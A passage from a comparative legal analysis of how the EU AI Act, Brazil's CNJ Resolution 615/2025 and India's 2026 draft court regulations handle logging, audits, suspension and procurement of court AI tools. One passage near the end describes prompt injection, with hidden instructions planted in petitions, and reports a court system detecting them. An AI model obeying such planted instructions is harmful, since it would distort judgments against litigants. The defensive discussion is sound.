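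The supplier is the first to decide whether its tool is exempt. It must document its reasoning before it sells the tool, and the national authority can ask to see the document. The supplier must also register the tool in an EU database. The Omnibus, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, shortened the database entry. The supplier must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds, so a litigant who looks up the tool there won't learn why the company considers it exempt.

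### The duties in order of use

Article 12 requires the provider to design a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, including the time of each use and the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for court tools. The Act doesn't settle whether their logs must include prompts and retrieved sources. A supplier could record only the user, the time and any error codes, and claim to comply. A court could answer that traceability has to suit the system's purpose, and that nobody can trace a false precedent in a draft judgment without the sources.

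Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the tool's accuracy, its known limitations, the circumstances that may create risks, and how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A court would benefit from asking for these instructions before it signs a contract, since they show what the logs contain.

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help users remain aware of automation bias, for which the bail studies discussed below offer evidence. These are technical abilities, and the Act does not address what happens when a judge overrides an output and then receives a worse appraisal. CEPEJ's guidelines at least free judges from having to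 justify each departure from an output.

Once the court starts using the tool, it has its own duties as deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. The court must follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the tool, keep logs and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems. The article requires overseers to have training and authority as well as competence. A clerk who may correct an AI draft but not reject it would lack that authority.

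If a court has reason to think that using a tool may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must also suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains. This duty is stronger than the rollback protocols that CEPEJ recommends, because a court that keeps using the tool breaks the law.

The threshold is fairly high, though. The Act uses the definition of risk in EU product safety law, which covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One invented precedent that a judge catches may not qualify, but the same precedent in forty signed orders probably would. Without searching its logs, the court might never notice that those orders share it. The Act also doesn't require the court to keep a manual fallback procedure, or settle whether it must keep paying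 for a tool it has switched off.

Many court tools rely on a model from another company. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components and made breaches punishable by fines. Companies that publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The court is not a party to the written agreement. A supplier that knows why its model invented a precedent may have to tell the provider, but this article gives the court no right to request the explanation.

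A court can take on the provider's duties by accident. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A court administration that set up a general chatbot for drafting judgments could become the provider in this way, and would then be responsible for logging, documentation and oversight design. The original provider normally has to help by providing documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a court should read a chatbot's terms of use before building on it.

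### A log that expires before the appeal

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

Suppose a court starts using a new drafting assistant in January 2028, and on 10 January a judge signs an order that the tool helped to draft. The losing party files an appeal on 7 February. The court and the supplier each keep logs for six months, so both delete the logs for this order on 10 July. In September the appellant's new lawyer notices that one of the precedents cited in the order does not exist. The appeal judges hear the case on 10 December, five months after the logs were deleted. They can see that the precedent is false and correct the order, but they cannot find out where it came from, and the court administration has lost its best chance of finding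 other cases with the same error.

The log existed for five months after the appeal was filed, but no one had a reason to ask for it, and the Act has no rule that an appeal stops the deletion. The log may therefore have been lost without anyone tampering with anything or missing a deadline.

The appellant could argue that six months, which is only the minimum, was never an appropriate period for a tool that drafts judgments. This seems right, because a log meant to make judgments traceable should last as long as someone can still challenge them. But winning that argument now would not recover this log. Data protection law also limits how long a court can keep logs. Article 26(6), as Blue Note Logic quotes it, makes an exception for other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, and that law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A court that wants to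 keep full prompts and case documents for years therefore needs a reason, and the time limits for appeals provide one.

The court could keep its logs until the time for an appeal has passed, and have the case management system preserve the relevant logs whenever a party appeals. The supplier would have to accept the same rule for any logs on its own servers.

### Who may supervise a court

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether products comply with EU law, will enforce the Act's rules on court tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, each member state must give this task to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. These authorities' work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

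Data protection law limits outside supervision more. Article 55(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data in their judicial capacity (the text is reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 55 GDPR Competence*). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this broadly in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022). A Dutch court had let a journalist see documents from a case file, and a party and his lawyer complained to the data protection authority. The CJEU held that the authority could not supervise this. According to the law firm Wiggin, it considered that deciding which documents to give journalists was clearly linked to the court's judicial role, and that outside supervision could undermine the independence of the judiciary in general. By the same reasoning, a court that gives a case file to an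 AI drafting assistant is very probably acting in its judicial capacity too.

The same office may therefore have different powers over one tool. As the data protection authority, it cannot examine how a judge used a witness's medical records in prompts. As the market surveillance authority, it can require the supplier to provide documentation and training and testing data. It can also obtain the source code if it has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. It can use these market surveillance powers without knowing anything about a particular judgment. Loomis had no authority with such powers to turn to.

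Logs are harder, because they mix technical records with judicial work. An authority could probably read version numbers and error codes without interfering with a judge, but reading the prompts in a pending case is much more likely to interfere. The Act contains no procedure for separating the technical records from the judicial work.

One solution is to let the judiciary supervise itself. Recital 20 of the GDPR suggests entrusting such supervision to bodies within the judicial system (privacy-regulation.eu, *Recital 20 EU GDPR*). The Data Protection Commission's *The supervision of personal data in the courts and certain statutory bodies* explains that the commission cannot supervise Irish courts acting judicially. Irish law gives that role to a judge whom the Chief Justice assigns. With technical staff, that judge could read full logs that an outside regulator should not see. But a judge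 who criticises a tool may be criticising colleagues or the administration that bought it, and few judges can examine software unaided.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but court tools stay with national authorities. The Commission still supervises general-purpose models, so a fault in a drafting assistant could involve a national authority for the product and the Commission for the model.

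Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, may obtain documents about a tool through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. They also keep any powers other laws give them to approach the supplier directly. An equality regulator could use either route to ask whether a supplier had tested a risk score for different error rates between groups.

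### What the delay means for courts

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. The main reasons its recitals give for the delay are that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the recitals, keeping the original date risked significantly higher costs.

Courts have some reason to welcome this. A court that wrote a tender in early 2026 would have had to guess what a compliant log looked like, possibly without a regulator to ask. If the standard later differed from that guess, the supplier might have charged for rebuilding the tool. Smaller court systems would have found this especially hard.

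The main objection is that courts are already using AI. Almost half of the states that answered CEPEJ's survey said their courts used generative AI. If a tool fails to store a prompt in 2026, nobody can reconstruct it in 2028, when some of the judgments from those years will still be under appeal.

For some tools, the delay is also longer than the sixteen months between the two dates. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Before the Omnibus, a drafting assistant first sold in October 2026 would have had to comply from the start. Now it may not have to comply until August 2030, almost four years later.

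The exemption covers a type of system, including copies sold later. If a supplier sells the first copy to one court in November 2027, a second court that buys the same design in 2029 also gets an exempt tool, because the exemption depends on the date of the first sale. Suppliers of language-model products change them often, and a significant design change would end the exemption. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change, and a supplier has an incentive to argue that it does not.

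The case for delay is stronger for accuracy requirements than for logging. Measuring the accuracy of a tool that interprets law is difficult, and a common standard would help. Storing prompts, sources and outputs is much easier, and courts could have started with that while they waited for the rest.

Some of the Act already applies, including its bans and its AI literacy duty. The Omnibus softened the literacy duty, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A court whose staff have such training is better prepared to supervise a tool, but it still has no legal right to the tool's logs.

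### Model clauses for public buyers

A court can write some of the missing duties into its contracts, starting from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are meant for public buyers of all kinds, who attach them as a schedule to a larger contract. They are a working document and do not represent the Commission's official position. The updated version came out on 5 March 2025, together with a template for AI that is not high-risk, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. A court that uses the clauses does not have to wait until December 2027, because a contract binds the supplier from the agreed date.

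| Matter | AI Act, once the duties apply | Model clauses | Left to the court to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the log | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Similar general wording | Prompts, sources, outputs, edits and approvals |
| Keeping the log | At least six months | Supplier keeps it for the whole contract, then hands it over | A freeze during appeals, and the court's own retention period |
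| Audit | National authority | Buyer or its independent auditor | An audit as soon as a fault appears |
| Stopping the tool | Court must suspend use if a serious risk appears | Stop function in the software | A right to suspend without paying |
| Model supplier | Written agreement with the provider | Description of the arrangement in the documentation | Audit and record duties that bind the model supplier |
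| Ending the contract | No rule | No termination clause | Grounds for termination and help with the move to another tool |

The record-keeping clause covers only logs under the supplier's control. If the supplier had controlled the log in the appeal example, the clause would have solved the problem, because the contract would still have been running in December 2028 and the supplier would have had to keep the January entry. The buyer's right to read logs in real time is optional. A court that leaves it out may have trouble reading the log during the contract, because the supplier's firm duty to hand it over arises only when the contract ends.

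Under the audit clause, the supplier must provide the information the buyer asks for, make its staff available for interview and give access to its premises. The buyer writes a report and may publish the conclusions. If the report shows a breach, the supplier must remedy it within a reasonable period set by the buyer, and is automatically in default if it fails. The buyer pays its own auditor and, unless the audit reveals a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs. A dispute over the fee does not entitle the supplier to stop work.

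This fee, like charges for extracting audit data, may discourage a court from asking for an audit. The court doesn't pay if the supplier is at fault, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the court doesn't know in advance whether an audit will find a breach.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because the buyer may audit only once per calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification. If a court audits its drafting assistant in February and finds false precedents in April, it may have to wait until January to audit again, unless the supplier has substantially modified the tool. The court can still demand all information necessary to demonstrate compliance, but the supplier could argue that this does not cover interviews or access to its premises. A court would need to add a right to audit whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect a fault.

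An optional clause on explanations addresses the secrecy that Loomis complained of. It requires the supplier to provide the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, including source code, data sets and the reasons for choosing the model and its parameters. The buyer may pass this information on to the people affected, as far as necessary. With such a clause, Wisconsin could have let Loomis check whether a corrected answer changed his score. Suppliers will probably resist the clause or charge for it, and a buyer in a hurry can leave it out.

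The clauses are weakest on the companies whose pre-trained systems the court's supplier uses. The technical documentation must describe these systems and the contracts behind them, so the court will at least learn who the companies are. But there is no flow-down clause requiring the supplier to impose the court's conditions on its own suppliers. The court's auditor can interview the supplier's engineers and find that the decisive records belong to a company with no contractual duty to the court.

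The model clauses also protect less data than they seem to. The supplier may not use the buyer's data sets for other purposes and must destroy them on request, but the clauses define data sets as those used in developing the system. On a strict reading, this excludes the prompts and case files that judges enter every day. A court should extend the definition to cover them, and make sure that a request to destroy data does not also cover logs needed for an appeal.

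The model clauses leave many matters to the main contract. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* lists payment, liability and the applicable law among the omissions. Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that its commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit into the wider contract. This matters especially for suspension and termination, because a supplier that ignores an audit report is in default, but whether the court can then stop paying, end the contract or claim damages depends on the main contract or national law.

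SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from a group of technology lawyers, provide standard terms with separate headings for suspension events, termination events and third-party suppliers. A court could combine such terms with the Commission's audit clause, but it would have to do so before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract.

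## Brazil: national rules for auditing and suspending court AI

In Brazil, the rules for court AI come from the judiciary. The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ) oversees the courts' administration and finances and checks that judges perform their duties, as the law journal article *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) explains. Only the Supreme Federal Court is outside its authority. The CNJ wrote its first AI rules, Resolution 332/2020, for the software of that time, which mostly helped courts manage cases. It replaced them with *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which also covers generative AI. The new resolution took effect in July 2025, and courts had until March 2026 to make their existing tools comply.

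Spohr and Fontanela (2025), in *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução*, examine whether the CNJ could lawfully regulate generative AI by resolution, without a statute. Using a resolution also means that most of the duties reach a supplier only through its contract with a court, because the CNJ supervises courts and not software companies. A Brazilian court therefore has to ask for logs, whereas the EU's AI Act will require the supplier to build them in.

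### Risk classes and registration

The resolution sorts tools into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk. Article 10 prohibits tools that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending when the prediction would be used as grounds for a judicial decision. A Brazilian judge therefore could not use COMPAS as the judge in Loomis's case did. The article also prohibits tools that rank people to assess how plausible their claims or testimony are.

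High-risk tools include those that weigh evidence, classify facts as crimes, or reach conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts. Low-risk tools include those that transcribe, summarise, anonymise or find precedents. Software that detects departures from a court's usual pattern of decisions is also low-risk if it supports human assessment rather than replacing it. Such software is one of the harder cases to classify under the EU Act.

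As in the EU, the same drafting assistant can be low-risk or high-risk, depending on how a judge uses it. If the judge decides that a claim is out of time and asks for a draft that says so, the use is low-risk, because the judge gives the instructions and settles the final text. If the judge asks the tool whether the claim is out of time, the use is high-risk.

The court that builds or buys a tool is the first to rate its risk, and it has a reason to choose the lower rating, which spares it an impact assessment and regular audits. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), a survey of 157 projects in 43 courts, found that courts had rated 108 as low-risk and only six as high-risk, although 56 projects generated text such as draft orders and judgments. These ratings may be right, since drafting under a judge's instructions is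 low-risk, but they depend on judges using the tools that way.

Courts must register every tool on Sinapses, a national platform for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing AI models. They must register a low-risk tool before it goes into production and a high-risk tool before development begins. But courts should preferably assess risk during testing, so a court has to recognise a high-risk tool before it has formally assessed it.

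### Who votes on the national committee

Article 15 creates a National Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary, with 14 full members and 13 alternates. The president of the CNJ appoints them. CNJ councillors, judges, CNJ staff and representatives of the judges' training schools can speak and vote. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak but not vote. Ten of the 14 full members appear to have a vote.

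A good reason to limit the vote is that prosecutors and lawyers appear before the judges who use these tools, and a vote would give them some control over how judges work. But the people most likely to be harmed by a biased tool also have no vote, and the voting members mostly come from the institutions that build and use the tools.

The committee can reclassify a tool, order an impact assessment, set the schedule for audits and restrict particular commercial language models. Its internal rules, CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), make it harder to raise a tool's risk rating than to lower it. Raising it takes an absolute majority of all ten voting members, while lowering it takes a simple majority of those present. At a meeting with the minimum attendance of six voting members, four votes could lower a rating, but raising one would take all six.

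The groups without a vote can still press for an audit. If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar and prosecutors may read its impact assessment and petition the committee to consider an audit. Under the internal rules, the chair can't shelve a petition from the bar, prosecutors, public defenders or a federal body without putting it to the committee, but this protection doesn't extend to a litigant who petitions alone.

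### One high-risk tool from registration to shutdown

Suppose a state court decides to build a tool that reads personal injury case files and suggests how much compensation to award. The tool is high-risk because it quantifies damage by applying the law to particular facts. The court registers it on Sinapses before building it.

Before judges can use the tool, Article 13 requires the court to document in plain language how it works, take measures against bias, and record the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind its results. The court must also use automatic logs "whenever technically possible". The logs should make it possible to check accuracy, investigate discriminatory results and detect misuse. The article does not list what they must contain, but investigating a discriminatory result would require the case documents and the suggested sum.

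The condition "whenever technically possible" matters little for a tool that the court builds itself, because the court can design it to keep logs. It matters more for a bought product whose supplier didn't build in logging. The resolution doesn't specify who decides what is technically possible, or what a court should do if a tool can't keep logs.

The court also carries out an algorithmic impact assessment, a continuing analysis of how the tool affects fundamental rights. Where possible, the public takes part and the bar, prosecutors and public defenders follow the work. The court publishes the conclusions on Sinapses. Under Article 16, the committee sets standard protocols for auditing every tool, where possible, before its introduction and periodically afterwards.

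A year later, an audit finds that the tool suggests smaller sums for claimants from poor districts than for others with the same injuries. The court must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them, along with their causes and the corrective measures. Biased suggestions probably count, because adverse events include incidents that harm the service courts provide. Three days may be enough to describe the problem, but finding the cause could take much longer.

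Article 8(2) requires the necessary corrective measures, including temporary suspension (immediate or scheduled), correction, and permanent removal of the tool or its bias. A scheduled suspension gives the court time to reassign staff and return to manual work, but the tool will influence more awards in the meantime. The resolution has no test for choosing between immediate and scheduled suspension, and it does not require a fallback procedure, which would make immediate suspension easier.

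It also doesn't name who must order the suspension. The court that runs the tool is the obvious candidate. The committee can set a deadline for correcting a breach, but the resolution gives it no express power to switch off a court's tool. A court could therefore keep the tool running while it works on a correction and argue that it is complying.

On the other hand, more kinds of fault can trigger these measures in Brazil than under the EU Act, which uses a test of health, safety and fundamental rights. Incompatibility with any of the Brazilian resolution's principles is enough, including reliability and legal certainty. A drafting assistant that repeatedly invented precedents would probably meet this test even if it didn't discriminate against anyone.

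If the court can't remove the bias, Article 8(3) requires it to discontinue the tool, cancel its registration on Sinapses and report its reasons and the measures it took. Outside experts may study the report. Article 25 requires the CNJ to announce and justify any removal of a discontinued tool from its public list, which reduces the risk that another court planning a similar tool won't learn of the failure.

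The resolution has no procedure for the awards that judges made with the tool's help. The court need not search for them or tell the claimants. With full logs, it could find every case in which a judge accepted a low suggestion, but the resolution sets no minimum period for keeping logs. Courts must keep the data sets used to develop a tool for at least a year after replacing or changing them, so a court might still have the training data after it has deleted the suggestions made to judges.

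### Auditing without the source code

Article 1(2) requires tools to be open to audit in a practical way, but auditors do not need unrestricted access to the source code. Courts must instead have other means of transparency and control over the use of data and over automated decisions. Under Article 23, a court need not deposit code or data on Sinapses if a licence prevents it from sharing them publicly, but it must then list the systems, databases and language models in the tool, with their versions and suppliers.

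These provisions still allow a serious audit if the auditor can run the tool. In the compensation example, an auditor could submit pairs of files that are identical except for the claimant's address and compare the suggested sums. This would reveal the bias without access to the code. Finding its cause may require the code or the training data. If the supplier withholds them as trade secrets, the court is in much the same position as Loomis.

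The problem is smaller in Brazil than it might be, because courts build most of their own tools. In the CNJ survey, courts or councils owned 133 of the 157 projects. The code was accessible internally for 95 projects, fully open for 32, partly accessible for 16 and closed to auditors for only 12. But many of these tools call a commercial model, so a court can inspect all of its own code and still have no access to the model that writes the text. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) surveyed 51 courts in November 2025 and found that 24 used Google's Gemini and 21 used OpenAI's GPT.

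Courts need contracts that fill this gap, but the resolution gives them only part of what they need. Article 20 lets a court demand an external audit or regular reports on data security. It does not require contracts to make the supplier help investigate an inaccurate output or pass the court's conditions on to the model supplier. The committee may propose technical commissions of qualified people to carry out audits. India's draft regulations, discussed below, have different rules on who may audit.

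### Recording AI use without disclosing it

When generative AI helps to write a judicial act, Article 19(6) lets the judge decide whether to mention this in the text. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

The two rules work well together for a court administration. It can count how many judgments involved AI and find those written with a faulty version, while judges don't have to attach a notice that might by itself lead the losing party to appeal. If Chubut had had these rules, the Esquel judge could have chosen not to disclose using a chatbot, but the court would still have had a record of it.

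The rules work badly for the losing party, who may have no reason to suspect that a record exists. Article 12 gives the bar, prosecutors and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports, but neither Article 12 nor Article 19 gives a party access to the record for a particular case. The resolution could have let a party ask the court whether AI was used to write the judgment, while keeping disclosure in the judgment itself optional.

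The record may also contain very little. Article 21 requires systems to label AI-generated products in their usage logs, but a court could comply by recording only that a judge used AI.

### When a court may delete prompts

Article 20(IX) requires contracted generative AI systems to protect privacy by design and by default, including the option not to store the history of questions and prompts, or to delete it. This prevents the supplier from later leaking or reusing confidential material in the prompts. But if nobody else has a copy, deleting the history also destroys the evidence needed for an audit.

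The direct conflict with Article 13 would arise mainly if a court contracted for a model that ran inside the judiciary and used it for a high-risk task. Article 13 requires operational logs only for high-risk tools, and Article 20 bans private or external language models from high-risk work.

The bigger problem is with low-risk drafting assistants. For these tools, the resolution requires the supplier to offer deletion but requires the court only to register that somebody used AI. A court can follow both rules and keep no prompts. If an invented precedent later appears in several judgments, the register will show which of them involved AI but not where the precedent came from.

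A court can solve this by keeping the two copies separate. Its own system could save the prompt and sources before sending a request to the supplier, and save the output when it comes back. The supplier could delete its copy once it has answered. The court would encrypt its log, restrict who can read it and keep it until the time for an appeal has passed. This is compatible with Article 20, which requires that deletion be possible but does not give every user the right to delete the court's records. The contract should require the copies to be kept separate, because a product with a "delete history" button might erase both.

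### The judge's freedom to depart, and private subscriptions

The resolution requires court AI systems to be designed so that judges and staff can override them. Article 10 bans tools that make human review impossible or leave the user wholly dependent on the result. Under Article 32, an output must not bind judges or staff, and the system may not restrict or replace their final authority. They must be able to correct an output and examine the data, premises and method behind it. Article 34 requires systems to let the responsible judge change anything the AI produces.

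Access to the method will be hard to provide for a commercial language model, the same difficulty that CEPEJ's call for interpretable models meets.

These articles don't protect a judge from a worse appraisal for overriding an AI tool. The committee monitors breaches of the resolution "without disciplinary character", but it may refer them to the competent body, and the quoted phrase doesn't cover how a court measures its judges' output. Courts listed faster proceedings as an aim of 105 of the 157 projects in the CNJ survey. A judge who often rewrites drafts will save less time, and the resolution lets each court decide whether to hold that against the judge.

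Article 19(2) gives judges and staff a different kind of freedom. If their court offers no AI product trained and customised for the judiciary, they may subscribe to one privately. Several conditions apply:

- Users must complete training on the tool's limits and risks.
- The company may not use their data for training or other purposes without express authorisation.
- Users may not enter sealed material unless they anonymise it first or effective safeguards protect it.
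- They may not use the tool for high-risk work.
- The judge remains fully responsible for the decision, and must tell the court about the use of such tools in chambers.

The argument for this rule is that some judges would use public chatbots anyway, and permission with conditions gives them a reason to report it. It also lets small courts that can't afford their own product keep up. In the November 2025 survey, CNJ found that 12 of the 51 courts relied on personal accounts, half of them free, and that 23 had no formal guidance on personal use.

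But the court loses most of its powers over an AI tool when a judge uses it through a private subscription. The contract is between the judge and the company, so the court has no right to audit the tool or demand its logs. The court's internal system can't automatically record browser chats on the judge's own account, so it relies on what the judge reports. The judge can also delete the history. If the tool is faulty, the court can tell judges to stop using it but can't switch it off. The national committee may restrict or ban a commercial model, but its internal rules require an absolute majority to do so.

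The condition on company data is also hard to enforce. A judge who buys a standard subscription will usually have to accept the company's terms, and may not know whether a later change to them allows training on user data. Courts could avoid much of this problem by buying institutional accounts, even when they can't afford a customised product. Article 19(1) already makes access that the court provides and monitors the preferred option.

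### What courts and the committee have done

The committee began work more than two months after the resolution took effect. The CNJ appointed the members on 27 August 2025, according to its *Portaria Presidência Nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), and work began on 30 September, according to CNJ's *Ata N. 2349177* (2025). In November the committee was still waiting for a proposal on how courts should handle prompts, and it postponed amending the resolution until courts had more experience with it, according to the minutes in CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025).

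Courts had adopted AI much faster. CNJ's *Boletim Técnico # 143* (2025) reports that a survey published in 2024 counted 140 projects across 94 judicial bodies. The later survey covered fewer bodies but counted 157 projects, 128 of which had started in 2024 or 2025. The two surveys from late 2025 show how far courts had met their main duties.

| Duty | What courts reported in late 2025 |
|---|---|
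| Register every tool on Sinapses (Article 24) | 51 of 157 projects registered, 42 due to follow soon, 21 with no plan to register |
| Assess each tool's risk (Article 9) | 40 of 157 projects not yet assessed |
| Carry out impact assessments of high-risk tools (Article 14) | Six high-risk projects; two impact assessments among all 157 |
| Record generative AI use in judicial acts automatically (Article 19) | 16 of 51 courts; 18 others said the question did not apply |
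| Publish information on performance (Article 39) | 13 of 157 projects had public performance reports |

Courts still had about four months to adapt existing tools, so these figures don't show how many missed the deadline. They also rely on the courts' own answers, and IT staff completed most of the forms in the survey of 51 courts. The low share of courts with automatic records rises to 16 of 33 when courts that don't use generative AI are left out. For logs in general, CNJ found that 21 courts had complete, auditable systems, 16 had partial ones and nine had none.

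One court described a project as medium-risk, a class the resolution does not include. The mistake is small, but it suggests that some courts were not yet working from the same rules.

The survey of projects recorded only one discontinued tool. The state court of Rio de Janeiro had tested it successfully in 2024 and decided to build its function into another product, ASSIS. No fault or bias was involved, so the case provides little evidence about the power to suspend.

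Staffing may explain part of the slow progress. Only 26 of the 51 courts had an AI committee, and 16 had a team that worked solely on AI. Courts named a shortage of specialists as a main difficulty in 49 projects. Members of the national committee serve without extra pay alongside their regular jobs, much like members of the New York committee, but the national committee oversees far more courts.

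The committee plans to rebuild the platform in response to the low registration figures. The minutes of its December meeting, CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), describe a "Sinapses 2.0" that would hold technical, operational and governance information on tools that courts build, buy or share. Courts would update it continuously, so the CNJ would no longer need annual surveys. The project had a team and a budget. A better platform may help courts that found the old one unsuitable, but it won't by itself persuade those that never intended to register their tools.

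In June 2026 the CNJ addressed prompt injection, a threat that makes logs more urgent. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions to the AI in a document, for example in invisible text, so that the model follows them when it reads the file. Galileu, the AI system of a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, had already detected hidden commands in a claimant's opening petition, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content, according to the CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026). The Superior Court of Justice then found more such petitions among its own cases.

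The CNJ concluded that formally stating that decisions remain human does not address this risk. Judges and staff also need logs, source references and a way to isolate suspicious content. If a hidden instruction made a drafting assistant leave out the defendant's best argument, the judge might see only a fluent summary. A log that kept the original document would let an investigator search for the same instruction in other cases.

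The note the CNJ sent to courts, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), proposes measures but does not order them. It leaves protocols for testing tools against such attacks, and the changes to Sinapses, for later. Some courts were still organising the basics at about the same time. In May 2026, two months after the deadline for adapting existing tools, the AI subcommittee of one regional labour court had risk classification, declarations of AI use and the reporting of adverse events on its agenda (TRT4, *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial*, 2026).

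## India: the 2026 draft regulations and their required contract terms

Brazil's resolution leaves courts to negotiate many of their contract terms, but draft rules in India list twelve matters that every contract for court AI must cover. The AI Committee of the Supreme Court of India (2026) published the draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, on 3 June 2026 and later extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them "Draft Regulations" in a speech on 1 October (ETV Bharat, *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges*, 2026), so any of the provisions below may change.

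The draft follows a white paper that the Supreme Court's Centre for Research and Planning issued in November 2025. The paper accepted AI for administration, translation and legal research but ruled out letting it replace human judgment in verdicts, according to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026). The draft adds institutions to apply these principles. An Apex Body at the Supreme Court would set minimum standards. The Supreme Court and each High Court would have a judge-led AI Committee to approve and oversee tools. An AI Secretariat of officers and technical experts would support each committee and do most of the daily work.

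Even if finalized, the regulations would not bind all courts at once. According to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026), the Chief Justice of each High Court would decide when they start there, and could start different provisions on different dates. A High Court could therefore begin using AI under the new rules and postpone the audits. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Mishra, Narain and colleagues at Jawaharlal Nehru University object that the draft never identifies the constitutional or statutory power behind it. They recommend binding rules for the Supreme Court and a model text that other courts can adopt, because High Courts have their own constitutional authority over procedure.

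### The compulsory contract terms

Many suppliers build their products on a closed commercial model, whose owner keeps its design and training data secret. These suppliers could easily meet some of the contract terms listed in Regulation 46(4), but could meet others only with the model owner's help.

| Required term | Power it serves | Could a supplier with a closed model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to court data and AI outputs | Seeing what the tool did | Yes, for the data it holds |
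| Cooperation with audits, and inspection by the Secretariat | Investigation | For its own software, but not for the model |
| Incident reporting | Investigation and suspension | Yes, for faults it knows about |
| Complete documentation of architecture and training data | Investigation | No, unless the model supplier discloses them |
| Explainability documentation for high-risk tools | Override | Only in general terms |
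| Consequences of breach, including suspension or termination | Suspension | Yes |
| Indemnity for harm caused by defects | None directly | Yes, at its own financial risk |
| Hosting on court premises or in a sovereign cloud | Seeing what the tool did, and suspension | Only if the model supplier permits such hosting |
| No retraining on court data without approval | None directly (it protects confidentiality) | Yes, if the model supplier accepts the same ban |

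The documentation term is the hardest to meet. A supplier that uses another company's model over the internet doesn't have the training records, and that company may refuse to share them. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, solves only part of the problem, because its publisher may also keep the training data secret. If courts enforced this term strictly, they could buy few products based on language models.

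The hosting term covers systems that process sensitive judicial data, which includes any personally identifiable information about parties, witnesses or their lawyers. Almost every case file contains such information, so a tool that summarises case files would have to run on court premises or in a "sovereign cloud", which the draft doesn't define. If a foreign company's data centre in India counts, some closed models could qualify, but fewer would if the state has to control the servers. Hosting benefits courts considerably, because a court that hosts a tool can store its own logs and switch the tool off without the supplier's help.

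However, the draft contains no express duty to keep an audit log. The AI Register that each court must maintain lists approved tools, their audits and their incidents, but not individual uses. A court could argue that its prompts are "court data", which the draft defines as any data a court generates or possesses, and that the supplier must give it access to them. That argument wouldn't oblige the supplier to store the prompts, or to record the model version and the sources retrieved.

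Regulation 43 requires courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with matters such as document analysis. This is almost the reverse of Brazil's approach, where the court must record AI use but the judge doesn't have to disclose it. An Indian litigant could learn that the court used a tool but find no record of what the tool did. The courts' form for declaring AI use might require more detail, but the committee didn't publish it with the draft.

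The draft also does not expressly require a supplier to pass the twelve terms on to its subcontractors, although two provisions may reach the company that supplies the model. No private entity may provide any service in connection with a court AI system without written approval, and this seems to include the model company. The twelve terms apply to "all agreements entered into with private entities for AI-related services", and a court could argue that this covers the supplier's own contract with the model company. A large model company may refuse to rewrite its terms for one High Court, but it would have more reason to negotiate if the Apex Body represented all the High Courts.

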